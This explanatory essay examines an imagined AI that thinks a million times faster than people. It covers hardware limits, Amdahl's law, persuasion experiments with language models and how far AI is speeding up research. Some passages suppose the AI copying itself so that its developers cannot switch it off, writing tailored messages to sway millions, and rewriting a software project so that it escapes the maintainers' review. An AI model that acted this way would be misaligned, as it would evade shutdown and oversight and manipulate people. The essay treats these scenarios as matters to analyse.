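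If a share s of a task has to happen in order and N agents split the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N).

With 10,000 agents, a task that is 1% sequential gets done only 99 times faster than with one agent. More agents would hardly help, but faster ones would speed up both the sequential and parallel parts.

The first machine that can do something is often slow at it. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one person argued that AI does every task it has mastered far faster than people do. Another replied that in 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if the programs had far more time to think. The Navier–Stokes proof took the agents a century of combined work, but similar proofs will probably take less time and money as models improve.

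### Whether a brain-like design could replace language models

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's figures for wires, has argued since at least 2020 that a design more like the brain may replace language models. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that once people find it, they could build a superintelligence very quickly on modest hardware.

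Byrnes expects language models to stop short of the most powerful AI, largely because of what people have done without help. Humans invented language, science and industry with no earlier civilisation's text to copy, whereas language models get much of their ability from imitating what people wrote. People's synapses also change as they work on a new problem for years, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it has to keep what it learns on the job in its notes. Byrnes doubts that notes can replace the learning that comes from changing synapses or weights.

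However, language models keep passing the limits critics predicted for them. The Navier–Stokes agents had fixed weights, yet they solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, partly by passing messages and building on one another's results. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century without finding its algorithm, so there is no particular reason to expect them to find it soon.

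The proof is strong evidence against a low limit on what language models can do. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's other claim, that a much more efficient design exists, because the brain learns from far less text and runs on about 20 watts. Developers would have enough computing power for such a design. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, 20 years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, well below what they now use to train a large language model. They lack the algorithm, which language models that do research might help to find.

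A brain-like design would also change the tradeoff between how fast copies run and how many can run at once. Batching works because every copy of a language model uses the same weights. Copies that learned as they worked would soon have different weights, and a chip would have to fetch each copy's weights separately. Cannell's objection that graphics cards can't read memory fast enough would then apply to every copy, and running 10,000 copies would cost nearly 10,000 times as much as running one.

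## What Cannell's accelerated mind would do: slow computers and persuasion

Cannell predicted that a mind running a million times faster than a person would be a poor engineer but a formidable writer. Computers would seem too slow to it for programming or research, so it would study people and write books to change their minds. Most of Cannell's arithmetic is sound. But readers pointed out ways the mind could work around the slow computers, and recent experiments suggest that writing faster helps a persuader only until it writes as fast as people read.

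### Waking up in front of a slow computer

In the sketch, the designers build a few artificial brains and raise them in a virtual world that imitates a human childhood. People watch from outside and control many of the characters. The designers don't reveal that the world is a simulation until they think the minds are ready. Then a character stops time, tells one of the minds the truth and shows it how to think a million times faster.

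The childhood would have to run much more slowly. People can speak and act only at human speed, so an upbringing among characters they control would take about as long as a real one. In the discussion, Cannell said the mind could have a detailed world at human speed, one with simple video-game graphics at 1,000 times that speed, or only a text terminal at a million times human speed.

At the top speed, a game that draws 60 frames per second would show a new frame every 4.6 subjective hours. A gigahertz workstation would seem to run at a kilohertz, slower than ENIAC, a 1945 computer that did about 5,000 additions per second.

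The table shows how long some ordinary waits would feel. It includes a speed-up of 1,000 because Cannell thought the connections available in 2011 would limit a real machine to between 100 and 1,000 times brain speed.

| Event | Outside time | At 1,000 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant server replies | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 28 hours |
| A small program compiles | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
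| A person says a sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | 5 weeks |
| A larger program compiles | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours | 11 months |
| A person reads 500 words | 2.1 minutes | 35 hours | 4 years |
| A person reads a book of 80,000 words | 5.6 hours | 7.6 months | 630 years |

Compiling turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Cannell said compiling even a simple program would take a subjective year. That is too pessimistic, since many simple programs compile in about a second. Cannell also ruled out designing processors and working out how proteins fold.

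One reader asked why hardware that could run a cortex so quickly couldn't also run other programs quickly. Cannell replied that a circuit laid out like a cortex would be fast only at the kind of work a cortex does, and that ordinary programs would still need ordinary chips.

### Whether it could usefully copy itself

Cannell thought a fast cortex would gain very little by copying itself to other computers. This is a common worry about advanced AI, because its developers could not switch off the copies. The mind would have to spend hundreds of subjective years writing and testing the software, and each copy would need thousands of graphics cards just to think at human speed.

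Sending the data would also take a long time. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, a copy would be 100 terabytes. Sending it at a gigabyte per second would take 28 hours, or about 3,200 subjective years. Running at brain speed, the copy would then add a millionth to the original's rate of thinking. Cannell later estimated that 1,000 cards could run 1,000 copies at that speed, but even those would add only a tenth of a percent.

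This is a good argument that copying would not make the mind much more productive, but a weaker one that the mind wouldn't copy itself. A copy could keep running if somebody switched off the original, and it could work at human speed on getting another fast machine built. The transfer would take three thousand subjective years, but that is little more than a day for everyone else, and the mind could slow itself down until the transfer finished.

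The argument doesn't apply to language models, which run on widely available hardware. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 is 671 gigabytes, so the same connection could send it in about 11 minutes. A copy would run as fast as the original on similar servers.

### Working around the slow computers

Several programmers who read the sketch thought that Cannell had given up on programming too soon. One pointed out that a fast mind could use many computers at once. Each would still be slow, but the mind could write one part of a large project while other parts compiled. A single mind would also avoid the meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting changes that come with adding programmers to a human team, since it would only have to remember what it had been doing.

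Another reader estimated how much this would help. If a programmer spends 10% of the working day waiting for computers, instant thinking would make the work only ten times faster. Cannell, who worked on video games, estimated the waiting at 10% to 30% of the day. But the reader had a list of more than a hundred separate improvements for one game. A fast mind could write them all and compile them together, which might make it 1,000 times as productive as a person.

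Cannell objected that the mind would have to wait a subjective year to learn whether a piece of code worked, and by then would have forgotten how it was written. The reader answered that a mind with so much time could write excellent notes and relearn the code after every test. Both thought the mind should start by building a compiler that could spread its work over many machines. Even if that took 100,000 subjective years, only about five weeks would pass outside.

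The programmers had the stronger argument. A thousandfold speed-up, though far below a million, would still let one mind do a thousand years of programming in a year. People also wrote important software in the 1960s, when they often had to wait overnight for a single test. When one reader made a similar comparison, Cannell replied that writing would still be the better choice for someone who thought a million times faster than everyone else. That may be true, but programming would still be the second-best option.

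A fast mind would have to wait for people as well as machines. For example, a programmer who improves shared software usually has to wait for its maintainers to review the changes. One reader suggested that a fast mind would instead copy the whole project, spend subjective months rewriting it, and then email the maintainers to say that a better version existed. If people switched to the new version, the mind would become its maintainer and no longer need anyone's approval.

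### Isolation and purpose

The most persistent critic thought that a human-like mind would go mad at this speed. It would wait more than a month for somebody to finish a sentence, and years of that would amount to solitary confinement. Very few people have lived without human contact for even ten years, which the mind would experience in just over five minutes of real time.

Cannell answered that some people enjoy long periods alone, that the mind could slow down whenever it wanted to talk, and that the builders could make two or three such minds to keep one another company. Slowing down solves most of the problem if the mind controls its own speed. As for company, the critic pointed out that minds with each other to talk to might care very little about humans, who would seem to them to take weeks to say anything.

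A separate objection was that nobody would assemble 100 trillion memristors into a working cortex by accident. The builders would know they were making something potentially much more powerful than themselves, and would have a purpose for it. The reader who raised this objection therefore saw almost no chance that the machine would start manipulating people without its makers expecting it.

This shows that the builders would have intentions, but they might fail to give them to the machine. They would have to judge its character from its behaviour in the simulated childhood, at human speed and before it knew its real situation. The builders' intentions could also be harmful themselves. For example, someone might build the machine to change millions of people's opinions.

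### A book every 30 seconds

A person reading 240 words a minute takes in about 24 bytes per second. A mind reading a million times faster would need 24 megabytes per second, well within the capacity of the connection Cannell had in mind. It could therefore learn psychology, philosophy, marketing and the history of religion from downloaded books. It would do best to request them in bulk, because each request to a distant server would take about a subjective day.

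Cannell imagined the accelerated mind writing one book per subjective year, which is one every 31.6 seconds, or a million per calendar year. An often-quoted UNESCO estimate puts the world's output at about 2.2 million new titles a year, so the mind would write nearly half as many books as all human authors combined. If it wrote 1,000 words per subjective day, it would finish four or five 80,000-word books per subjective year, and its output per calendar year would be about twice that of all human authors.

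Language models have already written this much text. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote the equivalent of 1.2 million books in under four days.

Getting people to read the books would be much harder. In the time one person took to read a book, the mind would write more than 600 others. Cannell's idea was that for each person there must be some message, written in the right terms, that would change that person's mind, not that any one book would convince everybody. Writing a separate book for each of the seven billion people then alive would take 7,000 years.

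Short messages are much more practical. At a million times the speed of speech, the mind would produce 2.5 million words per second. It could write 500 words to each of today's eight billion people in 19 days. Reading 5,000 words about each person beforehand would add four months. It could also hold a million conversations at once. If each person answered once a minute, the mind would receive one reply every subjective minute. Two subjective years would pass between replies from the same person, so the mind would need notes on what it had last said to them.

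Cannell's example of what one mind can achieve was the founding of Islam, in which one man's revelations became a book that helped turn a minor tribe into a world power. But Muhammad preached for more than twenty years among people who knew him, and his followers spread the religion through alliances, conquest and trade as well as the text. A faster author could not have sped up much of this, because it depended on other people.

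### What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Nobody can test a mind a million times faster than a person, but language models already write much faster than people, and researchers have measured how well they persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

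The average condition shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would shift it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the message takes less than one minute to read. The percentages imply a shift of about seven points for the message and ten for the conversation, so the message was far more persuasive per minute. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 5,267 people, in which a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds was as persuasive as a chatbot. Neither study tested anything as long as a book, but a mind whose audience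 had little time would probably do better with short messages.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared AI with human opponents. They ran 600 short online debates with 900 people in the United States. Half of the opponents, human and AI, received six facts about the other person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would move towards its side by 81.2% compared with an ordinary human opponent. If one of the two was more persuasive, it was therefore GPT-4 in

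1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

of cases. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not measurably better than a person. The human opponents were ordinary online workers, and the researchers measured opinions only right after the debate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations and cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

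| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | none | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 |
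| AI slowed to human pace | – | about 9.7 |
| AI at full speed | – | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in an experiment where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

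### Volume and skill

The most useful evidence about Cannell's scenario comes from slowing the AI down. At full speed, the models answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters, instead of leading by about four points.

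So roughly half of the AI's advantage over ordinary people came from volume. The rest must have come from something else, since the slowed AI still did about twice as well as they did. Salvi and colleagues' result also suggests that skill matters. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it did at least as well as its human opponents while writing less.

Writing more seems to persuade people by including more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across the 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, though this is only a correlation. The slowed AI differed in both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

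The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, people were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders made more false claims. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model in 2025 to make up facts, it became no more persuasive.

Much greater speed would let the AI convey little more text, because it already wrote faster than people could read. A person needs more than a minute to read 294 words, while a reply that arrived in a microsecond would save less than a second. Extra speed would therefore have to help by making each message better. In one second, a mind a million times faster than a person could spend 11.6 subjective days thinking about what to say.

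The evidence is limited, but it suggests that would help only modestly. In 2025, the researchers had models draft 12 or 20 versions of each reply and used another model to pick the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models with little other training, but only 0.6 for the leading commercial models. They also estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. A much better judge of people might gain more from the extra drafts, so these figures aren't an upper limit.

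### Messages fitted to each reader

Cannell's plan also relies on tailoring each message to one person, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile, in studies with 1,788 people in total. But in a large experiment reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, political messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' personal attributes were no more persuasive than general ones.

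Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive in debates with personal facts than without them, which seemed to support tailoring. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). Tailoring may still have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish that it did.

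The best estimate comes from the far larger study in *Science*. In that study, the models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some conditions also their age, gender and politics. This information added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results differ because researchers personalise messages in different ways, some using a reader's age or party and others using personality. These experiments show that a few facts about a person are not enough, but they don't rule out the kind of message Cannell described, because none gave an AI anything like a close friend's knowledge of the person. Even without a profile, an AI in a conversation can adapt to what the person has just said, which may partly explain why conversations persuade better than fixed messages.

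A fast mind could learn the most about people it dealt with every day. One reader of the sketch imagined the mind writing a book for each member of the team that built it, which would take 53 minutes for a team of 100. This is more plausible than persuading seven billion strangers, because the team would have a reason to read what the machine wrote.

### How long people stay persuaded

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

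Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this, and people would have to keep coming back. The participants were paid to take part, and the 2026 conversations lasted 14 minutes, which is a long time to spend on a political argument with a stranger. Messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mind with access to a popular website might have more influence than a better writer without one.

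A strategy that changes people's opinions might not get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that used AI models to ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money. In their summary of that work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at producing political action.

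*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion so far covers public policy and uses participants from Britain and the United States. People might respond differently to advice about their health, money or relationships, or to an AI they have talked with for years.

### Cannell's later assessment

Cannell's reply twelve years after the sketch, which called memristors overhyped, was more positive about the sketch's other predictions. Computing had moved towards highly parallel hardware, led by NVIDIA's graphics cards. Cannell also thought the story had been largely right, and for the right reasons, to predict that AI's early economic advantage would be in generating text. Influence over people, in Cannell's view, might still be the greatest early risk.

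Cannell's prediction about text was good, and hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week. The reasons behind it were less accurate. Cannell's mind turns to writing because its computers are too slow for anything else, whereas language models write well because they learned from an enormous amount of text. They also learned from computer code, and programming became one of their main uses.

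Today's models are also too slow to have the problem Cannell described. For a model that writes 16 to 225 times as fast as a person speaks, a 30-second compile is equivalent to a person waiting eight minutes to two hours. Such delays reduce the benefit of a faster model, but programmers have put up with similar ones for decades.

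## How much faster research would go

Most research involves waiting for experiments, computers and other people, so a mind that thought a million times faster than a person would not do a million years of research in a year, except perhaps in subjects that need almost nothing but thought. Reasonable estimates of the overall speedup in engineering and biology range from ten to a few hundred times. Outsiders have measured the effect of today's much slower models on AI research, and found that progress at one leading company had roughly doubled by October 2026.

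### Amdahl's law

A fast mind faces the same limit as a group of agents working in parallel, because the parts of a job that it can't speed up take as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If thinking takes up a share p of a project, and a mind does that part s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

The term 1 − p covers everything except thinking, such as growing cells or waiting for a delivery.

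| Share of the work that is thinking | Thought 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 909 | 9,901 |

The 90% row matches the programmer who spends a tenth of the day waiting for computers. Thinking a thousand times faster would speed up that programmer's work almost as much as thinking a million times faster. Even with thinking sped up a million times, a year-long project would go half a million times faster only if everything except the thinking took no more than 32 seconds.

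The formula treats the project as fixed, but a fast mind could change how the project is done. It might replace an experiment with a calculation, or plan so carefully that it needs fewer experiments. Most of the disagreement about fast research is about how much waiting a mind could avoid in these ways.

### Designing an engine

One participant in an online debate about fast AI worked through the design of a better engine. The AI does ten years of design work in a day and comes up with 1,000 candidates. Factories build all of them at once, which takes a month because casting and machining have slow steps. Another month goes on accelerated life testing, in which engineers run the engines hot and under extreme load to squeeze years of wear into weeks. If the design needs ten rounds of this, the project takes about 20 months, while human designers would need 100 years:

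1,200 months ÷ 20 months = 60 times faster.

A mind running a million times faster than the brain would do each round's ten years of design work in about five minutes instead of a day. Over ten rounds, that saves less than ten days. Getting the design right in three rounds instead of ten would save 14 months and raise the overall speed-up to 200 times. So the extra speed helps here mainly if the mind uses it to plan better tests.

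The example favors the AI by assuming that the factories and test stands for 1,000 engines already exist. The participant who proposed the example expected that building enough robots for this kind of work would take several years.

### Whether speed feeds on itself

The most dramatic forecasts assume that fast minds would work on making themselves faster. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky started from the observation that computers doubled in speed about every two years. If the researchers responsible were programs running on those computers, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. They would need two years for the first doubling, one year for the next and six months for the one after that:

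2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Twenty doublings would make the minds about a million times faster, and on this schedule the twentieth would come about two minutes before the four years ended.

The philosopher David Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Either could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other, because more intelligent designers would find better ways to build fast hardware, and faster designers would finish their designs sooner.

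Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether faster minds are more intelligent at all. If a society of minds lived in a simulated world, and the minds and the world sped up together, nobody inside would notice a difference or solve a problem they couldn't have solved before. People outside would see the results arrive sooner.

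The answer changes if the world stays at its old speed. A faster mind then has more time to think between events, like a chess player with more time on the clock, and can often choose better. Whether speed counts as intelligence depends on whether the problem has a deadline in outside time. Research usually has no such deadline, so speed brings discoveries forward without making a mind capable of discoveries that were beyond it. Vinge gives the extreme case of a fast-thinking dog that gains no human insight in a thousand years.

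Yudkowsky's series also needs new hardware at every step, and a new chip takes months to make. If no doubling could take less than three months, twenty doublings would take nearly eight years instead of four.

### Steeply rising difficulty

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, objected that designing better minds probably gets harder much faster than the designers improve. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes this and quotes his central example. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.7).

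That figure assumes that the team could only build a mind as intelligent as itself, although in the example it built one twice as intelligent. With this corrected, the AI could design a successor 1.4 times as intelligent as itself in the same amount of time. Naam's broader point still holds, because each later improvement would be smaller. If every generation had the same time and started from scratch, intelligence would level off at four times that of the original team.

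The effect on the halving series depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Spread over about 20 doublings, that means each doubling took roughly 15% more work than the last.

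| Extra work for each doubling | Time for the first three doublings | Time for a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | 4 years |
| 15% more, as with chips | 2 years, 14 months, 8 months | 4.7 years |
| twice as much | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years | 40 years |
| four times as much, as under Naam's square law | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years | 2 million years |

Chip research got harder far too slowly to stop the series on its own. However, the economists counted transistors, which kept growing in number after about 2005 while clock speeds rose very little. This record is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to make one mind think faster.

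Speed would also help less on problems where the work rises steeply with size. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a million-fold speed-up lets a mind handle problems 1,000 times larger in the same time. If the work doubles with every added element, as it does for some exact calculations in chemistry, the same speed-up lets it handle only 20 more elements.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that people rarely need exact solutions to such problems. Finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is a standard intractable problem, yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Naam used protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins without simulating the physics exactly. The essay also objects that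 Naam held computing power fixed, when an AI could acquire more, and that a small advantage in ability can have large consequences.

These answers refute the claim that complexity theory rules out rapid progress, but we still can't conclude that progress would be rapid, because nobody knows whether improving a mind is a problem with good shortcuts.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in 2008. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", and his main example was ageing. To find out whether a treatment slows ageing, researchers have to give it to living creatures and wait for them to grow old. A computer model could run faster than life, but researchers would still have to check it against real bodies.

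Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took this seriously in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that is otherwise very optimistic about AI. Amodei listed five things that can hold back a very intelligent system:

- Cells, animals, machines and people work at their own speeds.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, can only learn so much from existing accelerators.
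- Chaotic systems are hard to predict even for someone who understands them well.
- Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down change.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, but expected biology and medicine to advance only about ten times faster than usual, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is the limit if about a tenth of the work cannot go any faster. Amodei also expected the limits to loosen with time, as AI found ways around them.

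### Ways around slow experiments

A fast mind could choose its experiments better. Suppose it has 1,000 possible explanations. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments, but ten are enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations. As an example of how much thought can matter, Amodei gives CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists now use to edit genes. Researchers first noticed its DNA in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool.

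It could also run experiments side by side. With enough equipment, it could test all 1,000 explanations in the time one test takes. This helps less when the result of one experiment determines what to try next, as in the ten rounds of engine design.

Simulation was the main point of dispute in the engine debate. One side argued that a mind with centuries of subjective time could write far better simulators than any that exist, and would need only a few well-chosen measurements to make them accurate. The other side replied that published biology is a poor basis for this, because laboratories describe their methods vaguely, work under different conditions and often don't publish failures. Simulations also run on ordinary processors, and specialised chips might speed them up only about tenfold, so a mind that thought a million times faster would still have to wait for them.

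AlphaFold 2 replaced a great deal of laboratory work, but DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring. A fast mind could probably replace laboratory work on other problems very quickly if similar data already existed, but otherwise somebody would have to collect the data first.

The mind could also avoid slow processes by working on things that are quick to test. The person who argued for simulation suggested engineered cells, and pointed out that a population of fruit flies can double its mass every two days. At that rate, a milligram of living material would become a tonne in about 60 days, given enough food. An organism that grew this fast and followed instructions could replace many slow factories, but somebody would first have to design it using today's slow laboratories.

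### AI research at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's work. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

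METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would be roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

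The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have been slower. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR reached its conclusion about the cause.

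### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubled the company's progress, it probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, estimates how much more. The calculation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has four steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
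2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute).
3. With the same compute for experiments, researchers therefore have to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to around 10.

Staff at Anthropic have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra compares the effect to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This resembles running an artificial cortex a million times faster than the brain, but with a speed-up 100,000 times smaller.

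A mind running a million times faster than the brain would supply a million times as much labour. Under the square-root rule, algorithms would then improve 1,000 times as fast with no extra compute. Under Amdahl's law, progress would only double if half the work is waiting for experiments. The estimates differ because the square-root rule allows extra thought to make up for missing experiments, while Amdahl's law doesn't. Thomas Kwa of METR makes the stricter assumption in a model of Anthropic's programming, where work other than coding limits the overall gain from faster coding.

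Nobody has tested either rule at speed-ups close to a million. Cotra chose the square-root rule as a simplification for a tenfold speed-up, and it must fail at some higher speed-up, since researchers with no new results would run out of useful things to think about. Amdahl's law sets too low a limit if careful thought can replace some experiments.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. A fast mind would think of new training methods almost at once, and then compete with everyone else for the computers to test them.

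Small experiments can't fully replace large ones either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses algorithms that help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. A researcher who could run only small experiments might therefore discard the method.

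Davidson asks whether AI progress could speed itself up through software alone, the modern version of the speed explosion. Better algorithms need no new chips, so this progress wouldn't have to wait months for a factory. But if some past gains from algorithms depended on growing compute, progress would slow when compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms' gains every few months, before compute has grown much. Checking this would require data the companies haven't published.

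Cotra warns that, by a simple extrapolation, compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR's results make this worth taking seriously, but one doubling is weak evidence about the next few, which would have to come from researchers who are already waiting for compute.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

Outside AI companies, the effect is smaller. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, which is a speed-up of about 1.2 times for someone who works 40 hours.

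About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Amdahl's law predicts this shift when only the early stages get faster.

Checking the AI's output also uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. The true average saving could also be lower than the survey found, because the survey relied on people's own estimates and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI.

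Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and combined them with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. Researchers used Claude heavily for analysing data and writing, and hardly at all for physical work. In the model, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did everything except the physical steps, output could rise to 15 or 16 times its original level. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling means the remaining steps take about 6% of the original time. Anthropic presents its output estimates as scenarios, not forecasts.

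Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish tasks sooner. The respondents were all enrolled in a programme that gives academics access to ChatGPT. Finishing some tasks sooner also does little for a field if other essential tasks remain slow.

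### Which fields would change first

A fast mind would make the most difference where it could check its ideas quickly and cheaply. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a solution as soon as an AI produces it, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The table shows roughly how long one test takes and how many could be run one after another in a year.

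| Test | Typical time | Tests in a row per year |
|---|---|---|
| Run a short program | 1 second | 32 million |
| Check a long proof by computer | 1 hour | 8,800 |
| Breed a generation of fruit flies | 10 days | 36 |
| Train a large AI model | 1 month | 12 |
| Manufacture a new chip | 3 months | 4 |
| Follow a mouse through its life | 2 years | half of one |

Mathematics and theoretical computer science would speed up first, because mathematicians need no laboratory and can take many steps in a proof before checking any of them by computer. A mind running a million times faster than the brain could spend 2,700 subjective years on one problem in a single day. Its advantage would be greatest in long chains of dependent reasoning, which large groups of ordinary agents can't divide among themselves.

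Software research would speed up next, along with any science that already has more data than people have analysed. Astronomers and geneticists have huge public archives, and a fast mind could look for patterns in them without waiting for a new telescope or sample.

AI research falls in the middle of the table, since small experiments take minutes but large training runs take weeks. Chip design would also speed up only in part, since the mind could finish a design and test it in simulation long before a factory could produce the first working copy.

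Some subjects need no equipment, but their results are hard to check quickly. A fast mind could write a library of philosophy or economic forecasts in a day, but people would have to wait to see whether the forecasts came true, and philosophers might argue about the books for generations.

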